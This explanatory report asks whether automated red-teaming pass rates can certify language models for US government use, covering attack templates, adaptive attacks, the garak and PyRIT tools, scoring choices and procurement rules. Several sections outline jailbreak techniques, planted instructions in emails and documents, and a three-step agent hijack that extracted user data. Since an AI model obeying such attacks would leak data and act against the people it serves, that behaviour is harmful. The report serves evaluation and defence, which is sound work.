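# Can automated red-teaming pass rates certify a language model for sensitive government use?

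## What is being tested, and what would certification mean?

Automated red-teaming tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One program sends the model hundreds or thousands of hostile prompts, and a second program grades the replies. The pass rate is the share of prompts that the model handled safely. Government buyers have begun to consider pass rates when they decide which models their officials may use, including for some work that involves private records or classified material. How much a buyer can conclude from a pass rate depends on what the test measured and what the buyer means by "certified".

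### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Running it repeatedly produces a reply. Developers first fit the model to an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At that stage it can write abuse about as readily as harmless text. They then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the kinds of replies those people disliked less likely. Most refusals come from this safety training. Operators usually add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before any user input, and filters, which are separate programs that block suspect requests or replies.

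None of this gives the model a rule it cannot break. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training or instructions forbid. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the weakness in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) to the difficulty generative AI has in telling harmless requests from malicious ones. Some attackers ask the model to play a character with no limits. Others lead it towards a forbidden subject in small, innocent-looking steps, or use other AI systems to reword a request until the model complies. In December 2025 GAO concluded that no current generative AI system was immune.

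Safety training makes attacks harder. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compared models of three sizes and four types and released a collection of 38,961 attacks on them. The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. But these results only compare models with each other, and a buyer needs to know whether a given model is hard enough to attack for a particular job.

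Toxicity and jailbreaking are different problems, although many tests cover both. Toxicity is hateful, abusive or threatening language, and testers usually score it with an automatic classifier. A model can produce toxic text when nobody is attacking it, and a jailbroken model can reveal a confidential file in polite language.

### From war games to automated attacks

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the consent of its owner or buyer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union.

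By 2003, when the Defense Science Board published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, an advisory report to the Pentagon, the term also covered devil's advocates and independent critics. The Board singled out a US Navy programme, running since the early 1970s, that looked for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. It said the programme had lasted because its skilled staff had access to details of the target, were free to criticise, and answered to a senior official who could correct the problems they found. The Board's chairman called the Pentagon's wider record with red teams "mixed at best". One cause of failure the Board listed was a red team too weak to give the other side an interesting challenge. The same applies to software, since any system looks good against a weak attacker.

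Majumdar and colleagues date red teams in computer security to the National Security Agency's work in the 1980s, but organised test attacks on military computers began at least a decade earlier. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history of security in the Multics operating system, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to hold data of several secrecy levels on one computer system. The agency tested the system extensively in house, then let in test teams from across the intelligence community in July 1971. The teams penetrated the system so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal, and it was never certified for that use.

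Air Force exercises then found holes in Multics too, even though its designers had made security an explicit goal. The developers concluded that fixing flaws one at a time would never guarantee that none remained, so they wanted a proof that the design enforced the security policy, along with comprehensive testing. The Orange Book, the US military's 1983 criteria for secure computers, turned this thinking into a scale of ratings and required formal verification of the design for the highest one. Nobody yet has an equivalent for a language model, whose refusals are computed from billions of learned numbers. Evaluators have no small piece of code to check, so they attack the model and count how many attacks succeed.

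Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Developers afterwards paid people to test chatbots before release by writing questions that might provoke offensive replies, but this was expensive and limited the number and variety of questions. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second model to generate the questions and a classifier to pick out the target chatbot's offensive answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers to half a million questions, or 3.7%.

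The team also trained the attacking model to provoke offence, and the same chatbot's rate of offensive replies rose above 40%. The attacking model had settled on one pattern that worked, so 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The same chatbot could therefore have a pass rate of about 96% or of less than 60%, depending on how the questions were written. Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to manual testing. They claimed only that when no question draws a harmful reply, the tester has evidence of low risk on the kind of questions tested.

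Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the volume of new AI products at Microsoft made fully manual testing impractical, so their team built software to automate part of it. They still maintain that red-teaming is different from running a safety benchmark, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that someone has already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. On this view, a battery (a fixed set of attack prompts that a machine runs and scores) is closer to a benchmark.

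Official usage has been looser. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, under which any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system would count as red-teaming. They point out that security professionals expect a red team to examine an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. A buyer who reads that a model "passed red-teaming" should therefore ask which of these activities took place.

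### Test result, acceptance, authorisation, certification

Suppose a model passes 97% of a battery of automated red-teaming tests. People in government might use this pass rate in several ways, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

The 97% is a test result. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the international standard definition of testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object in a specified way. Testing does not include stating that the object meets a requirement. Someone else may use the result to support such a statement, but that is a further step and needs a requirement to compare the result with.

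The requirement can come from a contract. An acceptance criterion is a condition that a product must meet before the buyer accepts it, such as a pass rate of at least 95% on a named battery. Under the US purchasing rules in *46.101 Definitions*, acceptance is the act by which an authorised representative takes ownership of goods for the government or approves services as performance of the contract. *46.501 General* adds that acceptance acknowledges that the goods or services meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements. The model with 97% meets the criterion, but if the contract had no clause about leaking documents, the buyer learns nothing about leaks by accepting it.

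Permission to run the system is a separate decision, which federal agencies call an *authorization to operate*. Under NIST's definition, a senior official allows an information system to run and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation, based on an agreed set of controls. The official may believe the system has flaws but judge the remaining risk tolerable, given the controls and presumably the value of the work. An agency may rely on evidence that another organisation has assembled, but under NIST's *authorization to use*, its own official must still accept the risk.

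Certification is a formal statement that a system meets a stated requirement within stated limits, and others may rely on it. In the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps follow, only a body independent of both the maker and the user can certify a system. If the maker issues the same statement, it is a supplier's declaration of conformity. They consider such a declaration suitable where a fault would have minor consequences, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A developer that publishes its own model's pass rate has at most supplied material for such a declaration.

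Evaluators' independence can also weaken in practice. *How Certification Systems Fail* cites the Ware Report, a 1970 US task force study of computer security, which recommended that evaluators work on behalf of the head of the agency responsible for the system. The National Security Agency evaluated products against the Orange Book in roughly that way. Under two later schemes, FIPS-140 and the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and so has a reason to look for a lenient one.

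### What a certificate has to pin down

People who never saw the test will rely on the certificate, so the issuer has to write down what a tester might leave unsaid, starting with the property being certified. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Such a standard cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. For a language model, "safe" on its own is also too vague, but someone could try to test a property such as "does not reveal the contents of restricted files to users without clearance".

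A test result applies to the configuration tested, meaning the exact model version, system prompt, filters, tools and settings that the tester used. It does not cover the same model with another system prompt, or with access to a database that was absent from the test.

Certification depends on the conditions of use as much as on the machine. The Orange Book matched levels of assurance to the threats a system would face, from unskilled opponents to serious attack. Van Vleck notes that the Air Force ran its Multics machines for classified work in a secure environment where every user held a clearance. The same machines would have needed a stronger case for their security if they had been open to the public.

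A certificate also needs a level of confidence, which is a statement of how large the chance of failure could still be, given the amount and kind of evidence. It needs a period of validity too. Certifiers keep a certificate valid through surveillance, the standard term for systematically repeating the assessment. US rules for radio transmitters, for example, require certifiers to keep checking samples from the supplier or the market. Authorisations also go out of date. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a third-party playbook, quotes NIST guidance that lets an official replace the end date with a fixed schedule of reviews. For a language model, the period may have to be short because developers replace models often and attackers keep inventing methods.

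### Three uses

The same model can be nearly harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records, and note that one model could serve as both. Three government uses, ordered from least to most an attacker could gain, show how much the requirements can vary.

The first is a **chatbot that answers the public about benefits**. Anyone can use it. Some people will try to make it say something vile for a screenshot, and fraudsters will look for ways round the eligibility checks or, if the chatbot can access case files, for other claimants' details. Most users have no hostile purpose, and they may suffer most when it fails. An abusive reply embarrasses the department, but a confident wrong answer about eligibility can cost a family months of income. Small factual errors can also do harm. Perez and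 colleagues found their chatbot giving out real hospital telephone numbers as its own contact details.

The second is an **assistant that summarises sensitive internal documents**. Its users are employees, but it also reads material written by outsiders, who may be attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who hides instructions in an email so that a tool summarising the inbox passes a malicious link to the inbox's owner. An employee might also use the assistant to get at files beyond their clearance. The obvious risk is a leak, but a slanted summary could be worse, because an official may act on it without opening the original, and the error could go unnoticed.

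The third is an **agent with tools on a classified network**. An agent is a model that can act, for example by running programs, searching databases or sending messages. The likely attackers are insiders and foreign intelligence services, which have time and money. Cutting the network off from the internet keeps most people away from the agent, but documents still come in from outside. An attacker can plant instructions in them that make the agent act on the attacker's behalf, which is called agent hijacking.

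Microsoft's red team carried out such an attack on an ordinary product in three steps. It got the system to reveal its internal functions, used planted instructions to make it write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. On a classified network, a similar failure could expose sources or alter records before anyone read the output.

Does a high pass rate on a battery of automated tests justify an independent body in stating, for others to rely on, that a particular configuration of a model is safe enough for one of these three uses? For each use, "safe enough" has to mean that the likelihood and severity of failure, against the attackers it will attract, stay below a limit that an accountable person has set in advance.

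## How does an automated battery turn attacks into a pass rate?

An automated battery starts with a list of harms, such as fraud or hate speech, and ends with a pass rate. The people who set it up make choices at every stage, and some can move the pass rate by tens of points without any change to the model.

### From harms to forbidden goals

A harm such as "fraud" is too broad to test directly, so testers break it into forbidden goals, which are specific things the model should refuse to do, such as explaining how to forge a particular kind of document. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, a software company's guide to a testing pipeline still in preview, lists eight default categories of harm: illegal activity, hate speech, security and malware, violence, fraud, sexually explicit material, misinformation and self-harm. A language model then writes prompts for each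 category, varying the supposed user's region, demographic group and writing style to reflect the range of people who might misuse the system.

None of these categories covers an assistant that reveals one claimant's file to another claimant. Buyers can add their own categories by describing them in ordinary language. Red Hat's example is a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss executives' pay. Red Hat warns that a description phrased as a prohibition can stop the generator from writing the prompts, which would leave the category thinly tested.

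Other batteries rely on human writers. MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, hired companies to write the prompts for AILuminate, a family of benchmarks that covers 12 categories of hazard. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts that developers can use for practice and to train a model. It keeps another 12,000 private for the official test so that developers can't train on them.

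### Wrapping the goals in templates

Most current models refuse a forbidden request if the user makes it plainly. Testers therefore use attack templates, which are reusable patterns that put a request in a form the model may not refuse. Ten templates applied to 200 requests give 2,000 attacks.

Many templates are semantic attacks, which use fluent, ordinary language and change how a request is framed or worded:

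- Role-play asks the model to answer as a character. It tests whether refusals hold when the model is writing in someone else's voice.
- Fiction places the forbidden material inside a story, and tests whether the model notices that the story contains usable instructions.
- Professional framing supplies a respectable purpose, such as research or police work. It tests how far a claim that the model can't check will change the answer.
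- Rewording swaps alarming terms for mild or vague ones, which shows whether the model responds to the meaning of a request or only to certain words.
- Translation tests whether safety training carries over to other languages. Red Hat's pipeline uses Mandarin Chinese by default and translates the replies back into English for grading.

Novelists, researchers and Mandarin speakers also send harmless requests in all of these forms. A battery with only forbidden goals can't show whether a model refuses those harmless requests too, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

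Contextual attacks manipulate the context of a request. In the simplest, the user claims authority, for example as a system administrator, to test whether the model treats the claim as proof. A stronger version replaces the system prompt with hostile instructions. Members of the public who use a benefits chatbot can't normally do this, so the result is weak evidence of how well that chatbot would resist its likely attackers. The replacement also removes the department's own system prompt, which may be part of the protection the department wanted to test.

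Gradual escalation spreads an attack over several turns of a conversation. It tests whether the model keeps track of where the conversation is heading, which a battery of single messages can't measure. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attack success rates for single messages and for conversations of several turns. The rates differed by about 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and by about 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A buyer therefore can't estimate one rate from the other.

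The last group of contextual templates puts hostile instructions in a document, web page or email that the model has to read. These templates test whether the model can keep the material it is processing separate from its user's instructions. This matters most for the document assistant and the agent with tools, and much less for a chatbot that reads only what its users type.

### Fixed templates and attacker models

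A fixed template produces the same prompts for every model, which helps a buyer compare bids and lets anyone rerun the battery later. But developers may have seen the templates, especially the published ones, and trained their models to refuse those prompts.

Instead of using fixed templates, testers can use an attacker model, a language model that writes its own prompts and revises them based on the target's replies. Attacks revised this way are called adaptive attacks. In one common method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attacker model develops several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Red Hat's pipeline uses this method last, and only on prompts that the target has refused in every earlier form. The final wording may have nothing in common with the original prompt, so the software records which goal each attack came from.

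Revising attack prompts a few times can make them much more effective. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which the effectiveness of prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that succeeded against one system were often less effective against others. A fixed list of prompts would therefore probably be strong against some models and weak against others, and the buyer could not tell which from the score.

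In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods, each with the same budget, on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Their own adaptive search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for an earlier automated attacker, 18 for template attacks and 12 for human experts. The team tested its own method on only one model, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Still, the search had to cover all six of the team's threat categories and discard near-duplicates, so variants of one trick couldn't inflate its count. Without such a rule, an attacker model can get stuck on a single pattern, as Perez and colleagues' model did with the word "invisible".

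Results from attacker models are hard to compare because each target faces different prompts, and the success rate depends on the attacker's capability and number of tries. A contract can specify both, but a 90% pass rate against a weak attacker with three tries is still a different result from 90% against a strong one with fifty. Testers can get some of the benefits of each approach by running a fixed set of prompts to compare targets and an adaptive set to see how much the fixed one missed.

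### Running the attacks: garak, PyRIT and ViolentUTF

The testers next connect the software to the configuration they want to test. Adding a filter can be enough to change the result. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a table of AILuminate grades, the 2024 model Mistral Large is graded Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. A department that bought the model because of its Good grade, then left out the filter, would be running a system graded Fair.

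garak is a free scanner supported by the chip company Nvidia, and Red Hat built its pipeline on it. garak has more than 190 probes, each of which looks for a particular weakness, and it can test anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools. One probe pleads with the model for a Windows 10 licence key, and a matching program, which garak's developers call a detector, checks the reply for one. The project is still changing quickly, and garak's command reference from October 2026 describes a pre-release of version 0.17.2.

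Default settings matter because busy testers tend to keep them. Unless the tester or the probe supplies a system prompt, garak uses a placeholder that tells the model only that it is an AI model and that this is a system prompt. Results obtained with the placeholder therefore apply to a configuration that no department would deploy.

The default number of samples also matters, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. By default, garak sends each prompt five times, while Red Hat's pipeline collects two replies. If an attack works on one try in ten and the tries are independent, two tries have a 19% chance of exposing the weakness and five have a 41% chance, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through.

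PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) comes from Microsoft's AI red team. Users choose a target and a *scenario*, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* defines as a reusable package of attack strategies, datasets and scoring. PyRIT can send single messages or run multi-turn conversations. Microsoft released version 1.0.0 in July 2026 and 1.1.0 in September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a guide by the consultancy Rubinlake. Version 1.0.0 included some techniques adapted from garak, so a model that passes both tools hasn't necessarily faced two independent sets of attacks.

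ViolentUTF puts both tools behind one web interface so that ethicists, compliance officers and other people who don't write code can run tests. Nguyen (2025), a US federal employee writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Demo* that it was used on a flagship AI product in a large government department. FedScoop, a news site, found related projects in the US General Services Administration's code repository.

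ViolentUTF also runs tests that aren't attacks. Nguyen used it to ask 21 models multiple-choice questions about whether imaginary employees would follow security rules, and even leading commercial models answered only about 51% correctly. That result is useful for assessing a model that will advise on insider threats, but it doesn't measure resistance to attack. A buyer who receives "a ViolentUTF score" needs to ask which component produced it.

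### Grading the replies

A program called the judge decides whether each response counts as a failure. Early versions of PyRIT looked for fixed text, such as a password the model was supposed to protect, or the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that this didn't scale to more complex tests, so Microsoft's team began using language models as judges. These judges also make errors, such as missing harmful content that follows a polite disclaimer.

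Some judges give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the attacker achieved the goal. Others rate the harm, typically from 1 to 5, and the software converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose which scores count as failures. The pass rate will be lower if replies in the middle of the scale count as failures than if only the worst replies do.

Replies that are neither refusals nor full answers cause a similar problem. Red Hat's judge sorts replies into four classes: complied, rejected, alternative (a redirection or partial answer) and other. The pipeline marks a prompt as unsafe if the model complied even once, and as safe only if it refused every time. A prompt that drew partial answers but no full compliance falls between the two. Partial answers don't raise the headline figure, the attack success rate, which Red Hat defines as the percentage of test prompts that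 got past the safety controls under any strategy. Yet a partial answer to a request about a weapon or a confidential file might give an attacker all they need.

The tester also needs a rule for technical faults. If the target returns an error code, Red Hat's software records a refusal, perhaps because some filters block requests by returning an error. PyRIT has a separate outcome for errors, and DefectDojo, a platform that imports PyRIT's results, treats an error as no evidence about the target either way. If half of all requests timed out, counting them as refusals would halve the attack success rate per response.

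### Counting the failures

In general, the attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and the pass rate is one minus that share. This leaves open what counts as one attack. Consider a battery with 200 forbidden goals, 10 templates and 5 samples of each combination:

200 × 10 × 5 = 10,000 responses

Suppose the judge marks 100 of 10,000 responses as failures. The pass rate per response is 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99%. If those failures are spread across 60 of the 200 goals, the model complied at least once with 60 goals it should have refused, so the pass rate per goal is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

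Both figures are correct. The pass rate per response is the chance that the model resists an attack picked at random from the battery. The pass rate per goal is the share of forbidden goals that no attack in the battery achieved. A determined attacker doesn't pick at random and needs only one success, so for an agent on a classified network, the pass rate per goal is closer to what the buyer wants to know.

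If a report gives only the 99% pass rate per response, the pass rate per goal could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. Each goal receives 50 responses, so all 100 failures could fall on just two goals, which would give a pass rate per goal of 99%. If they fell on 100 different goals, it would be 50%.

Testers can also change these figures unintentionally. If they add ten templates that never work, the battery grows to 20,000 responses and the pass rate per response rises to 99.5%, while the pass rate per goal stays at 70%. If they keep the original templates but take one sample instead of five, they should expect about 20 failures among 2,000 responses. The pass rate per response stays at about 99%, but 20 failures can affect at most 20 goals, so the pass rate per goal rises from 70% to at least 90%. A contract that sets a minimum pass rate per goal must therefore also set the number of samples.

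Adaptive attacks make counting by response even less informative. PyRIT ends a multi-turn conversation as soon as the judge marks the objective as achieved. If that happens on the tenth turn, the record has nine safe replies and one failure. Counting by response gives the model a 90% pass rate, even though the attack succeeded.

Weights come in when the battery covers several categories. If *p* is the pass rate in a category and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, then the overall score is:

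score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … 

Suppose 150 of the 200 goals concern toxicity and 50 concern leaks of confidential data, and the model fails on 30 goals in each group. Its pass rate per goal is 80% for toxicity and 40% for leaks. The buyer requires a score of at least 75% to accept the model.

| How the buyer counts | Score | Accepted at 75%? |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | 99% | Yes |
| Per goal, every goal equal | 70% | No |
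| Per goal, 90% of the weight on toxicity | 76% | Yes |
| Per goal, half the weight on each category | 60% | No |
| Per goal, 80% of the weight on leaks | 48% | No |
| Per goal, worst category only | 40% | No |

The model gave the same 10,000 responses in every row. Counting every goal equally is still a choice of weights. Here it gives toxicity three-quarters of the weight, because the testers wrote three times as many toxicity goals as other goals. The threshold is also a choice. At 70%, the model would pass if every goal counted equally, and at 95%, it would pass only if the rate were calculated per response.

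Changing the weights also shifted the rankings of ten models in a real evaluation, though not a red-teaming one. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored the models on how their behaviour affects users.

A buyer can avoid some of this by choosing weights for the intended use before seeing any results. The buyer might reasonably give abuse substantial weight for a benefits chatbot, but should put most of the weight on leaks and planted instructions for a document assistant. Setting a separate minimum for each category is safer still, because a high pass rate on abuse then can't make up for a low one on leaks.

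### From pass rates to grades

Buyers often want a single grade, and tools supply one by comparing a model with other models. garak's *Calibration* describes how the developers run the same probes on a collection of recent models, then calculate the average pass rate and the standard deviation, which measures how much the models vary. The target's *Z-score* is the number of standard deviations it falls above or below that average. If the average pass rate on a probe is 30% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model that passes 50% has a Z-score of +2, which is well above average even though the model still fails half the time.

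garak can also combine the results into a single score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, using the method in its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*. The software grades each probe on both its pass rate and its Z-score and keeps the worse grade. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the two most important tiers of probes. Low grades pull this kind of average down sharply. In the final average, the top tier counts twice as much as the next. If four top-tier probes have grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, their ordinary average is 4 but their harmonic mean is 2.5. If the next tier has a harmonic mean of 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) ÷ 3, or 3.0.

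This design makes a serious weakness harder to hide, but the developers still warn that relying on the overall score instead of the full report is always a security risk. No garak score is stable from one version to the next, and the developers expect the overall score to get worse as the tool improves. A contract that demanded "at least 4.0 on garak" would therefore need to name the version and settings. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" to whether the results are scientifically valid, because scores from different probes have no common scale.

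AILuminate's designers were more willing to let a grade support a decision. Ghosh and colleagues wanted one top-level grade that would help non-technical people answer yes-or-no questions, including whether to buy a system. They start with the percentage of responses that break the benchmark's rules:

*S* = (unsafe responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

They then divide *S* by the score of a reference system. They set that score by taking the two best performers among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) and using the worse of their results. A system is Very Good if it has at most half as many violations as the reference, Good if it has between half and one and a half times as many, Fair up to three times as many, and Poor beyond that. Only Excellent has an absolute standard, a violation rate below 0.1%. As small open models improve, the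 reference should become stricter, so a system could drop from Good to Fair without changing.

These grades mostly describe how a system compares with the market, and the market may not be good enough for the buyer's purpose. The main AILuminate test also assumes a naive or moderately knowledgeable user who sends one message. Ghosh and colleagues say an expert who tailored attacks to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

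A draft companion benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, adds publicly known jailbreaks. Of the 39 systems tested, 35 got a lower grade under attack than without it, including five that fell from Good to Poor, and none did better than Good under attack. On that benchmark's scale, Good covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, which implies that the reference system failed about 15% of the time. A department that required a Good grade for jailbreak resistance could therefore end up with a system that gives an unsafe answer to more than one attack in five.

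## What do governments ask for before they buy or deploy a model?

A US agency that wants a language model for its staff or the public must follow several sets of rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, has issued memoranda on how agencies use AI, how they buy it and how they guard against political bias in it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has its own terms for AI suppliers. Separate security rules cover the computer system the model runs in. Most of these rules call for testing or evidence of it, but they let the agency decide how much of the testing should be adversarial and what result is good enough.

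### Testing before use

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on the use of AI, M-25-21, applies its strictest requirements to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

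The testing has to reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. An agency that can't see the model's code or data may query the service and observe its answers, or give test data to the vendor and collect the results. An automated red-teaming battery also works by querying the service, so it could supply part of the required testing. OMB lists deliberate manipulation of an AI system as a source of risk, but it doesn't require agencies to test with attacks. It doesn't mention red-teaming or a minimum score in the testing requirement, so an agency could apparently meet that requirement with a careful test of ordinary use.

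The definition of high-impact AI also leaves gaps. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for deciding who can apply for benefits or who stays eligible for them. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules might fall outside the definition, although its mistakes could still cost a claimant money. An assistant that summarises documents might too, because an official makes the decision and the summary is only one input. The definition depends on how much a decision formally relies on the system's output, which is a poor guide to how much an attacker could gain from the system.

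Intelligence agencies are exempt from these requirements, and so are small, short pilots that an agency's chief AI officer has approved. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver where law and policy allow, but they don't have to publish test results.

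### Testing before purchase

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires agencies to test the products that vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must also let them keep evaluating a product after they buy it, for example every quarter.

An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The vendor shouldn't have access to that data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. The agency therefore can't rely on published prompts, because the vendor can see them too. Prompts about bomb-making and hate speech would also be a poor match for an assistant that will summarise case files.

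The agency can instead let the vendor do the testing. It then has to monitor the work closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A score of "97% safe" alone would be far from enough. The agency would need at least the prompts, settings, replies and grading rules.

M-25-22 also gives agencies the easiest way to put a pass rate in a contract. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one falls short. One of those standards could be a minimum pass rate on a private test battery, though OMB doesn't suggest a figure. Under the memo, contracts can't stop agencies from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally, but OMB doesn't tell agencies to publish them.

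An agency also needs an authorization to operate before it deploys any AI system that it operates as an information system. OMB treats this authorization as separate from the decision to accept the risk of a particular use of AI. The official who authorizes the system mainly considers its computer security, while the official who accepts the AI risk has to consider how its answers will affect people. A pass rate might inform both decisions.

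### What vendors have to hand over

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. OMB notes that model cards often include benchmark scores, but the memorandum doesn't specify which scores a card must contain or how high they should be.

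An agency that wants more assurance may, but does not have to, ask for bias test results, benchmark scores on honesty and accuracy, or information about the vendor's use of red-teaming. The red-teaming OMB means here looks for biased answers, so a model could do very well on it and still reveal confidential files in response to a cleverly worded request.

Hickok (2026) criticises memorandum M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair if M-26-04 is read alone, since vendors supply everything on its compulsory list. But M-25-22 requires agencies to do their own testing where they can. How much protection this gives depends on whether agencies have the staff to do it.

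Agencies often buy models through resellers or software companies, which may add their own filters and system prompts. OMB suggests, but does not require, that agencies ask these companies to disclose such changes. Without that information, an agency can't tell whether the developer's published scores, including pass rates, apply to the configuration it is buying.

The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. OMB encourages agencies to apply the same principles to national security systems but doesn't require them to. For those systems, it refers agencies to the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles, among other policies.

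### GSA's contract terms

GSA went further and wrote a right to test into its AI contract clause. It issued a first draft in March 2026 and a revised one on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version took effect on October 19. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its programme of standing contracts for commercial products. The clause departs from GSA's own purchasing regulation, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

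Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the central provision. It lets the government run automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias, unsolicited ideological views and anything else the government chooses. The provision does not require testing and sets no pass mark. GSA ran tests of this general kind on the chatbot Grok.

The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension could last only until the vendor had satisfactorily dealt with the performance problems. The final wording does not tie suspension to test results, so a vendor with good scores is in a weaker position than under the draft.

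Under GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would have used its own benchmarks to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor would have had to supply the tools to run them automatically. GSA could have shared the results with the contractor to help it fix problems, but would not have had to reveal the test data or methods.

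GSA's draft also proposed that a system must not refuse to produce an output because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A typical red-teaming battery counts a refusal as a pass, but under the draft contract the same refusal might have been a breach if the request served a lawful government purpose. A buyer therefore has to decide which refusals it wants before it can judge whether a high refusal rate is good.

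Models also change after purchase. According to Will, the final clause gives the contractor seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or worsens the model's performance. This notice gives the agency a reason to repeat its tests, but the contractor judges which changes are material, and an update it considers minor could still invalidate an old pass rate.

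### Cloud security and defence

Most agencies use commercial models through cloud services, which come under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Independent assessors check each service against a set of security controls, and the assessment has traditionally included a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the service. The programme publishes a list of authorised services but not the full security reports.

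FedRAMP authorisation includes adversarial testing of the cloud service by a third party. This testing can show whether an intruder could steal stored conversations, but not whether an ordinary user could get the model to disclose a file that the model is allowed to read. A department would therefore be wrong to treat either FedRAMP authorisation or a jailbreak pass rate as a substitute for the other.

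Congress has told the Pentagon to develop something closer to a standard for models. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to assess the AI models the department uses and write a common framework for these assessments. The framework isn't due until June 2027, so it has no public pass mark yet.

The public rules are least thorough for agents with tools on classified networks, even though this is the use where an attacker could gain the most. Classified requirements may fill some of the gap, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

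### The agreement between CAISI and GSA

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that measures the capabilities and security of leading AI models. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try out AI models and agencies can compare them. The aim is to evaluate performance, security and functionality in the real work that people do on the platform (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). Such evaluations are a better basis for a purchasing decision than a general score.

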